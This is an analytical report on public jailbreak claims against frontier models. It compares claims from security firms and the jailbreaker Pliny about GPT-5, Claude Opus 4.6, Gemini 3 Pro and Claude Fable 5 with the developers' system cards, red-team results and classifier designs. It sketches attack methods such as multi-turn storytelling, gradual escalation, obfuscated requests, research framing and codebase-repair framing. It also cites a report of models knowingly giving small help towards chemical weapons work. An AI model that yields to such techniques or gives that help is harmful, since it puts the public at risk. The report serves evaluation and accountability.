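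A jailbreak of Google's model would be no surprise, because Davies reported that the UK institute had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested. The reported speed is harder to accept. In his figures, getting past the safeguards on biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. AIM may have had a method ready, or Google's protections may have been weaker than those of other developers. AIM may also have counted an answer as "practical" that a specialist would have found vague or wrong.

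AIM's record does not help to choose between these explanations. Yu says in *When AI Stops Answering and Starts Acting*, an abstract for a talk by one of the firm's staff, that AIM has jailbroken every frontier model it has had access to, "hardened ones included". If so, a success against Gemini 3 Pro does not show that the model is weaker than its rivals. Only the effort required could show a difference, and AIM would have to record its attempts and hours in the same way for each model.

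### Claude Opus 4.6: thirty minutes, announced five days later

AIM made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. The fullest account is CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, which reads like the firm's own press release. In it, AIM says it bypassed the model's safety mechanisms "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6", which is one day after the actual release date.

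Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026) reports that AIM began testing the model immediately after its release, broke it within half an hour and announced the result five days after the release. The break may therefore have happened on the first day, though only AIM can vouch for that.

The press release does not include prompts, the number of attempts, the name of a judge or any reply from Anthropic. It is also inconsistent about what the model produced. The opening refers to instructions for smallpox and the nerve gas sarin, but a later passage gives the pathogens as anthrax and smallpox and does not mention sarin.

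Anthropic states in the Opus 4.6 system card that it released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of deployment and security measures. When the company introduced these measures in 2025, they covered biological weapons but not chemical weapons such as sarin. If that was still true in February 2026, a sarin answer would show that the model's own refusals had failed but would reveal little about the classifiers. Detailed smallpox or anthrax instructions would be much more serious, because the classifiers were meant to block them.

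AIM attributes the break to a drop in how often the model refuses queries about AI safety research. It says the system card reports that Opus 4.6 refused only 14 per cent of these queries, down from about 60 per cent. AIM calls this change "a near-universal jailbreak vector" and says its team used it on several sensitive topics.

People who study AI safety have to ask about deception, sabotage and attacks, and a model that refuses 60 per cent of their questions is not much use to them, so the fall in refusals is not in itself a flaw. AIM argues that the model became easier to fool when a harmful request looked like research. That could be true, but it remains a hypothesis because AIM doesn't report how often the same harmful requests succeeded against Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, with and without the research framing.

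Anthropic said in its launch post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model's safety profile was as good as or better than that of any other frontier model. It cited low rates of misaligned behaviour, which means acting against the wishes of the developer or user, for example by hiding sabotage. A model can have a low rate of such behaviour and still be jailbroken by a determined attacker.

The harmless response rate of about 99.2 per cent is more relevant, but it does not cover jailbreaks, and AIM was looking for an exception under what it calls "specific prompt conditions". The figure could be correct even if AIM's account is accurate in every detail.

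Anthropic published some of the most useful evidence in a report on sabotage risks on 10 February, around the day of AIM's announcement. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the report's finding that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some settings where they operated a computer. In some cases the models knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways".

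Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate the weaknesses it reported in Opus 4.6, so its report is more credible than a press release from a firm that sells security testing. But the report does not confirm AIM's claim, because small acts of assistance during computer tasks are far less serious than step-by-step instructions for making a pathogen. It does show that Anthropic knew of weaknesses that a headline refusal rate would not reveal.

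### The releases of autumn 2026

There appears to be no public record of a jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra in the days after its launch. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* bases this claim on offline tests and on "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The word "remediation" suggests that testers found jailbreaks that worked and that OpenAI fixed at least some of them, which would have left outsiders fewer easy openings.

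Robustness is only one possible reason that no break of Astra was reported. OpenAI released the model on 3 September to "a limited set of organizations", with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Most community jailbreakers therefore could not have tried it on the first day, whereas Pliny had access to GPT-4o within hours of its release. Someone may also have posted a break of Astra that no journalist covered.

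Google's recent releases have been even more gradual. At first only selected partners had Gemini 4 Argon. By mid-October it was more widely available, and thezvi mentioned its "robust safety report" in *AI #190*. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon later that month, thezvi complained in *AI #192* that nobody could use it yet and that access might take weeks. Outsiders cannot jailbreak a model on the day it is announced if they cannot send it prompts.

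General news coverage from October does not seem to report a break of Argon or of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. That is weak evidence that neither model was broken, because the first claims usually appear on X or in private groups. The same caution applies to the November releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models.

On 15 November, six days after Fable 5.2 came out, *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) predicted that the model would be trivial to jailbreak by 2035. Mcmurchie's argument is about how old safeguards age, and a jailbreak of the new model would have supported it, but the post does not report one.

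Staged releases also affect how to measure the time it took to break a model. GPT-4o was announced and made public on the same day. Astra, Argon and Carbon were announced before the public had access, so a break "two weeks after launch" may come only a day or two after ordinary users get the model. Future records should include both dates.

### Does Pliny break every major release?

Pliny has a reputation for breaking almost every new model within hours or days. In its notes to *Jailbreaking AGI*, which it describes as Pliny's first major podcast, Latent Space credits him with "jailbreaking every frontier model". The blogger apurvns says Pliny jailbroke GPT-4o and has done the same to every major model since, "within hours, sometimes minutes".

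The dated evidence that flagship models were broken soon after release is much thinner than their reputation for it suggests. For GPT-4o, there is a time-stamped post and a reporter's account. The evidence for o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, is poor. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As contains ChatGPT-4o's interpretation of two of Pliny's posts. The chatbot read one as a claim to have bypassed o1's restrictions and the other as a complaint about being locked out of the model. This shows at most that Pliny claimed a break. It doesn't give a time after release or any detail of what the model produced.

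The dated claims about GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the table came from security firms. Pliny may well have broken those models too, and the posts may still be on X. But supporting a claim about every release would require a list with a date and result for each, and nobody seems to have published one.

In the 2024 interview, Pliny said that some systems were much harder to break than others. The hardest were those that limited the kinds of input a user could send and those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation, such as Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Haiku were among the easiest. Developers have since strengthened their filtering with classifiers, so how easily Pliny broke GPT-4o in 2024 is a poor guide to how easily a flagship can be broken in 2026.

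Pliny also turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic, according to the podcast notes. Pliny may have had good reasons, such as objections to the terms. But a challenge with set questions and a known judge would have let outsiders compare the result with other people's attempts, which a post on X doesn't allow.

A large community of practised jailbreakers can probably get some forbidden answer out of most openly available flagships within days of release, though an explicit lyric would count. Davies found that every system the UK institute tested could be broken, and AIM says the same of every frontier model it has tried. The evidence does not establish that Pliny or anyone else regularly gets accurate weapons instructions from new models that quickly.

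## How did the first-day breaks of GPT-5 compare with its system card?

OpenAI released GPT-5 and its system card on 7 August 2025. Within about 24 hours, three security firms said they had got the model to produce harmful content. Most of their findings are compatible with the card. NeuralTrust and Tenable each demonstrated a kind of attack that OpenAI had already said could succeed, while SPLX scored the model on its own scale. The sharpest disagreement is over whether GPT-5 resisted attacks as well as GPT-4o, its predecessor in ChatGPT.

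### The figures in the card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. It compares the fast model with GPT-4o and the reasoning model with o3, an earlier reasoning model. When someone announces a jailbreak of "GPT-5", they may have jailbroken either model.

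On its Standard set of harmful requests, OpenAI says that its recent models perform close to perfectly. For jailbreaks it used its adaptation of StrongREJECT, which counts the answers that do not break OpenAI's policies. The results, in per cent, were:

| Type of prompt | GPT-5 reasoning model | o3 | GPT-5 fast model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
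| Violence | 99.9 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.9 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Sexual content | 99.5 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 96.1 |

Each GPT-5 model scored close to its predecessor, but the fast model gave unsafe answers to 5.2 per cent of the violence prompts and the reasoning model to 0.1 per cent. A figure of 99.9 per cent safe answers for "GPT-5" therefore covers only the reasoning model, although the fast model handles most questions.

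Scores were lower on the Production Benchmarks, a set of deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published in September for a coding version of GPT-5, reports that the reasoning model scored 91.2 per cent on violent crime and 79 per cent on non-violent crime, compared with 82.9 and 71.7 per cent for o3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports 78.2 and 72 per cent for the fast model's 15 August version, which may differ slightly from the one OpenAI launched.

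OpenAI also reported that the fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the exploitation failures to be of low severity. OpenAI said the model had become worse at following higher-priority instructions when a user tried to override them, and promised a fix.

### Safe completions

GPT-5 was also the first flagship that OpenAI trained with "safe completions". Earlier models learned to either comply with a request or refuse it, so a lot depended on how innocent the request sounded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), OpenAI's paper on the method, gives an example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering question and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

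The new method judges the answer. The model learns to choose between answering in full, giving general information without operational detail, and declining with an explanation and some safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for good answers, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

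Suppose a thorough but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety and earn 0.1, while a safe general explanation with useful references might earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each prompt. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and openly malicious ones.

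OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. An answer now breaks the policy if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so GPT-5 may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not usable instructions. An outsider who gets GPT-5 to discuss a dangerous subject has therefore found a failure only if the answer contains the kind of detail the policy forbids.

OpenAI also meant safe completions to help with requests that hide the user's intent, like those NeuralTrust and Tenable used to attack the model. It claimed an improvement over refusal training but did not say that disguised requests would always fail.

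### Red-teaming before the release

According to the card, more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on red-teaming. They tested for jailbreaks, prompt injection, biological weapons risks and the planning of violent attacks, and spent some of the time comparing GPT-5's answers with o3's.

OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks through the API, and they reported 46 potential ones in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for developing biological weapons, and said its monitor would have blocked all three. In a separate exercise run by Gray Swan, testers made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and succeeded 277 times (0.98 per cent).

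The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found several ways past the model's own refusals. One of its jailbreaks got past every layer of OpenAI's strictest safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this on release day and wrote that the jailbreak "is being patched", but it expected that anyone developing such an attack would set off many warnings and lose their account.

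Microsoft's red team also tested the reasoning model, using more than 70 in-house experts and almost a million automated conversations, and found it "highly resistant to single-turn, generic jailbreaks". The team said that tailored attacks over several turns might occasionally succeed, but that they took a lot of effort and generally produced content of only moderate severity.

### The Molotov cocktail demonstrations

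On 8 August, NeuralTrust published *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025), which describes a multi-turn attack that hid the request inside a story until the model gave instructions for a Molotov cocktail. The target was gpt-5-chat, apparently the API's name for the fast model. Jordà tried a single objective, recorded a "successful instance observed" and called the results qualitative. He does not say how many attempts it took, and he removed the instructions from the published excerpt.

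SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quotes NeuralTrust referring to "controlled trials", which sounds like a larger exercise than the one in Jordà's post.

SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that three groups, NeuralTrust, SPLX and the cybersecurity company Tenable, broke GPT-5 within a day. Tenable also obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail, using a multi-turn attack that escalated gradually, and says it needed only four questions. It published screenshots of the conversation but did not say whether the fast or the reasoning model had replied.

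Both firms chose instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, a standard target for showing that a jailbreak works. Anyone can find out how to make this simple petrol bomb without an AI model. According to the system card, OpenAI's automated monitors for GPT-5 screened conversations about biology, so neither demonstration tested them. If the instructions were as detailed as the firms say, the model's own training did fail.

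### What SPLX measured

SPLX ran a much larger test. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), also published on 8 August, reports on more than 1,000 adversarial prompts in each of three setups. The first had no system prompt. The second had a basic one with generic safety instructions, and the third had a "hardened" prompt produced by SPLX's own software. SPLX then ran the same tests on GPT-4o. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

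| Setup | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | GPT-5 | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| No system prompt | GPT-4o | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-5 | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-4o | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-5 | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-4o | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

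"Security" covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, and "safety" covers harmful content and potential misuse. "Business alignment" covers commercial conduct, such as whether a company's chatbot refuses off-topic tasks or promotes a competitor. The overall score also includes a fourth category for invented facts, spam and manipulation, in which GPT-5 scored 100 with either system prompt. The overall score therefore partly measures how well GPT-5 would behave as a customer-service assistant.

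The 89 per cent failure rate that many people associate with SPLX's test of GPT-5 does not appear in the firm's report. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) gave GPT-5 failure rates of 89 per cent without a system prompt, 43 per cent with the basic prompt and 45 per cent with the hardened one, and GPT-4o a rate of 71 per cent without a prompt. These rates are exactly 100 minus SPLX's overall scores, so someone probably calculated them that way.

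Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* called the figure an "89% jailbreak success rate", and United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering* said that GPT-5 had failed 89 per cent of security tests. According to SPLX's *Overview Page*, part of its documentation, a score depends on how many tests failed, how severe and probable each failure is, and which risks the user has marked as priorities. Subtracting GPT-5's score of 11 from 100 therefore gives neither a jailbreak success rate nor the share of tests it failed.

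Business conduct does not explain GPT-5's poor result. Between the basic and the hardened prompt, GPT-5 improved in security and business alignment and stayed at 100 in the fourth category, but its overall score fell by two points. Only the safety score dropped, so harmful content probably counts for much of the overall score. On safety alone, GPT-5 trailed GPT-4o in every setup, by 46 points with the hardened prompt.

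Some of the scores are odd. GPT-4o's security score fell from 82 to 52 when SPLX gave it the basic safety instructions, which should make a model harder to attack. The scores may vary a lot from run to run, but SPLX gives no margins of error. It also does not say which GPT-5 model it tested or who judged the answers.

SPLX showed one successful attack, an obfuscated request for bomb-making instructions. SecurityWeek quotes GPT-5's reply only up to its promise to explain exactly how to build a bomb.

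### Where the two sets of evidence conflict

OpenAI wrote that the fast model "is close to parity with GPT-4o" on StrongREJECT, while SPLX found GPT-5 well behind GPT-4o. If SPLX tested the fast model, its result comes closer than any other outside result to contradicting the card. But OpenAI's statement covers only StrongREJECT, and the card also discloses that the fast model had become worse at keeping to higher-priority instructions. A model with that weakness would gain less from a hardened system prompt, and in SPLX's test GPT-5 gained far less than GPT-4o did. SPLX may therefore have measured the effect of a problem that OpenAI had already disclosed.

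Microsoft's remark that multi-turn attacks need a lot of effort is harder to reconcile with Tenable's account of a jailbreak in four questions, but Microsoft was describing the reasoning model and Tenable may have reached the fast one. It is also unclear which model SPLX targeted with its obfuscation attack. SPLX calls the attack one of its most effective techniques, which would count against "highly resistant" if the target was the reasoning model, but SPLX gives no success rate.

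NeuralTrust's result does not contradict the system card. OpenAI had reported that the fast model gave unsafe answers to about one in twenty violence prompts containing known jailbreaks, and a single success is weak evidence about a rate. The result showed that GPT-5 could be talked into describing a petrol bomb, but OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

The card contains no claims about promoting competitors or staying on topic, so SPLX's business tests neither confirm nor refute the card's claims. Neither does SPLX's conclusion that GPT-5 without a system prompt is "nearly unusable for enterprise". That conclusion may be useful to a company building a chatbot, which would normally write its own system prompt.

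SPLX's overall scores can't be compared with OpenAI's figures because they measure different things. OpenAI's 94.8 per cent is the share of answers that complied with its policies, whereas SPLX's 11 is a score that weights failures by severity and likelihood across four subjects.

SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) reported that the conclusions of NeuralTrust and SPLX "align". They align loosely, in that both firms found weaknesses, but NeuralTrust's one success against one model can't corroborate SPLX's score, which came from a different test on a model that SPLX did not identify.

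All three firms had products to sell. Jordà ends by recommending red-teaming and an "AI gateway", which is the kind of product NeuralTrust offers, and Tenable ends with an advertisement for its AI monitoring tool. SPLX made its own product one of the test conditions. It claimed that its hardened prompt brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", but the overall score was slightly lower with that prompt than with the basic one. A score of 55 also falls in the band that SPLX's documentation labels high risk. SPLX published these results even though they undercut its sales pitch, which is some reason to think it did not manipulate them.

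Nobody appears to have published a replication of any of the three results. NeuralTrust and Tenable described their attacks in enough detail for other researchers to try to replicate them, at least until OpenAI changed the model. SPLX's scores would be much harder to check without the full set of prompts and the grading rules.

### OpenAI's response and the later figures

OpenAI did not publicly dispute the breaks. A spokesperson told SC Media that the company was "continually improving safeguards" against exploits such as jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) reports that a spokesperson responded to a question about SPLX's findings by pointing to the StrongREJECT test. That was a weak answer to the multi-turn attacks because the test does not adjust to the model's replies.

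Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had "probably" run very specific tests that were "not industry relevant". This understates the card's testing, since Microsoft and the UK institute did try the kind of tailored attack a skilled outsider would use. It is a fairer criticism of the StrongREJECT figures, which OpenAI chose to cite in its defence.

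Tenable says OpenAI promised fixes, but OpenAI does not seem to have linked any particular change to the three reports. The August jailbreak results are still in the card, and the only dated addition is a section from April 2026 on the model's written reasoning. In August 2025, CyberScoop quoted the card as listing "more than 9,000 hours" of red-teaming, but the card now lists 5,000. Either CyberScoop misquoted the card or OpenAI changed the number without noting it.

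OpenAI updated the fast model on 3 October, mainly to improve its replies to people in distress. Its StrongREJECT scores also rose, for example from 94.2 to 96.8 per cent on violence prompts.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the August version of the fast model 68.3 per cent on what OpenAI again called an adaptation of StrongREJECT. Sixteen days earlier, OpenAI had given the same version between 92.6 and 96.7 per cent, depending on the type of prompt. In the addendum, the October version scored 85 per cent and the reasoning model 97.4 per cent.

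OpenAI did not explain the drop. The most likely reason is that it had removed the prompts that all its models handled safely, as it said it did for GPT-5.2 a month later. Removing them should raise every model's failure rate by the same factor. With the four types of prompt weighted equally, the August version's failure rate rose about sixfold, from 5.3 to 31.7 per cent, and the October version's about fivefold, from 3.1 to 15 per cent. The reasoning model's rose about ninefold, but from only 0.3 per cent, so rounding has a large effect on that factor. The factors are similar enough that the removal could explain most of the change.

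Both sets of figures can therefore be accurate, but they give very different impressions of the model that NeuralTrust apparently attacked. In August OpenAI reported that the fast model was about level with GPT-4o and gave safe answers to roughly 95 per cent of jailbreak prompts. On the harder set, much the same model gave unsafe answers to nearly a third of the prompts. OpenAI's own result on the harder set qualifies the August card more than anything the three firms published. GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model that OpenAI introduced in November, scored 97.6 per cent on the harder set.

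## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was reported jailbroken?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline that Friday night. Two jailbreak reports appeared in those three days. Pliny posted one on X, and Anthropic replied that it showed no breach of the model's safety systems. Amazon's researchers produced the other, which reached the US government and led to an export-control order. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with an additional classifier. Neither report disproved the main claims Anthropic had made at launch, but some of those claims gave readers a wrong idea of what the company had tested.

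### The launch claims

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but differs in the classifiers around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages of screening for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this language model on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and then on attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which Fable 5 acts on its own, because those would allow large-scale misuse.

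When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Through the API, the request fails with a reason code unless the developer has switched on this fallback. Anthropic said in its launch post that the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. More than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback. A further classifier covered work on building frontier AI models, and Anthropic had already changed how that one behaved by 11 June.

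The usual refusal figures barely reflect any of this. Anthropic tested single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API without a system prompt, 96.94 per cent of Fable 5's answers were harmless, compared with 97.09 per cent for Mythos 5 without the classifiers, a difference within the margins of error. On claude.ai, Fable 5 scored 98.51 per cent. Opus 4.8 did slightly better in both settings. The classifiers presumably don't cover most of the 16 areas, so these scores mainly describe the model's own training. About three in a hundred harmful requests through the API got a harmful answer without any jailbreak.

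Anthropic based its case for a general release on other tests, in which attackers tried to get the model to carry out offensive cyber tasks such as writing ransomware or exploiting a vulnerability. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually manage, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. Anthropic gives these results in the card:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
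|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions within hours; later some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
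| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method, about five on another | One exploit of a Firefox vulnerability; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Uneven blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No compliance with harmful single requests |
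| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task, with restarts | 5% of tasks completed (Opus 4.8: 57%) |

The most widely repeated figure was 1,000 hours. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". In the system card, it estimated the effort at "on the order of 1,000 hours" from the number of attempts, and said the attempts were on Opus 4.8. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so many must have been quick. Participants also had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not go back a step after a block.

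The launch post did not make clear that the external red-teaming was done on Opus 4.8. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that Anthropic had subjected Fable 5 itself to over 1,000 hours of it. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable stand-in, since it ran behind the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data. But it is a different model with its own trained refusals, and a more capable model might give more help to an attacker who got past the safeguards.

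Anthropic also gave more prominence to a partner's clean result than to the UK institute's less favourable one. The unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests, even with 30 public techniques. Within a few hours, the UK institute got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These results are compatible, because Anthropic could prepare for public techniques and the institute developed its own. Anthropic's launch post reported the partner's result in full but said only that the institute had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The institute cautioned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

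Anthropic also wrote in the launch post that on more complex and realistic tasks it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks of its "production system". By then, Trajectory Labs had exploited the Firefox vulnerability through a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards. Anthropic's statement is accurate if "production system" means Fable 5 alone, but then the public bounty did not test the production system either. Anthropic still counted the bounty, in which nobody broke the stand-in, while leaving out the Trajectory Labs exploit.

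### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's four replies

Shortly after the release, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described combining several AI agents to draw out information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and what was allegedly the model's internal system prompt. The leaked prompt is weak evidence about the model's safety, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

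An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. This is plausible, because a conversation with Fable 5 can contain answers from Opus 4.8, and a set-up with several agents may involve several models. An answer from Opus 4.8 would suggest that the classifiers had worked. But Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly which outputs it meant, and a cropped screenshot might not show the notice that another model has taken over.

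Anthropic said that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources. A chemist or security specialist could check this for any text legible in the screenshots, but nobody seems to have published such a check. Even if Anthropic is right, it has not shown that the classifiers worked. It had set them to divert most biology and chemistry requests away from Fable 5, including harmless ones, so a chemistry answer from Fable 5 may mean that a request slipped past a classifier, even if the answer wasn't dangerous.

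The spokesperson also argued that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models, and that this does not disable the separate classifiers. This explanation fits the material on psychological manipulation, because none of the classifiers in the launch post covers that subject. But three weeks later, Anthropic listed training the model to decline dangerous requests among Fable 5's defences. By that account, talking the model out of a refusal bypasses one safeguard, though not the one Anthropic relies on most.

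Finally, Anthropic said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content. It could do this review because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Outsiders could not repeat the review, and it would have found only what Anthropic's staff or monitoring tools recognised as dangerous.

Outsiders also had very little time to test Pliny's method. Fable 5 was unavailable to customers from the night of 12 June until 1 July, and it returned with a different set of classifiers. Based on SecurityWeek's report, Pliny probably got Fable 5 to discuss subjects it would normally have declined. There is no public evidence that the model gave Pliny the kind of help the classifiers are meant to block.

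### Amazon's warning and the export-control order

Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS, and is a partner in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected defenders its Mythos models. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, with concerns that Mythos and Fable could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

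Amazon has said almost nothing about what happened. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* quotes a spokesperson as saying that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It also cites Politico's report that Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get the model to provide restricted information related to cyberattacks. It is not clear whether they were testing the model on their own initiative, though one of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

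The Decoder reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had alerted officials. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. None of the other companies seems to have published a finding, so their warnings add no evidence about the jailbreak.

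Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a national security threat. Both could be true if the early talks covered the jailbreak but not national security.

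According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not meet that deadline. It says it received the formal directive at 5:21 pm, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. The Decoder instead reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the evening directive, which does not fit the accounts in Axios and Fortune.

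The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The total shutdown therefore resulted from how the government wrote the order, and does not show that officials had found every use of the model dangerous. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British employees from doing research.

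The order is weak evidence about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Reuters got no immediate reply from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, and the government does not appear to have published a technical explanation. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had acknowledged that possibility in the card, but every developer that releases a model takes the same risk. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

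Officials may also have had other reasons to act. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same method, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said the White House had never raised the subject with it. The Decoder cited a source who believed the dispute had more to do with the administration's poor relations with Anthropic than with the security risk. If so, the same jailbreak in another company's model might not have led to an order.

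### What the technique got out of Fable 5

Amazon has kept its report private, so Anthropic is the main source for what the researchers found. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

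On 30 June, in its post on the model's return, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Its 12 June statement gave a milder picture because it did not mention this code, which is closer to an attack than a list of flaws is. Anthropic may not have had the full evidence on 12 June, when it said that the government had given it only a verbal account, but it had by then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

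Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. It reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also reported that all eight models it tried reproduced the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

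This is a strong argument about the results in Amazon's report, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and published few details. It does not say how many attempts each model needed, or whether it told the weaker models where in the code to look, which would have made the task much easier.

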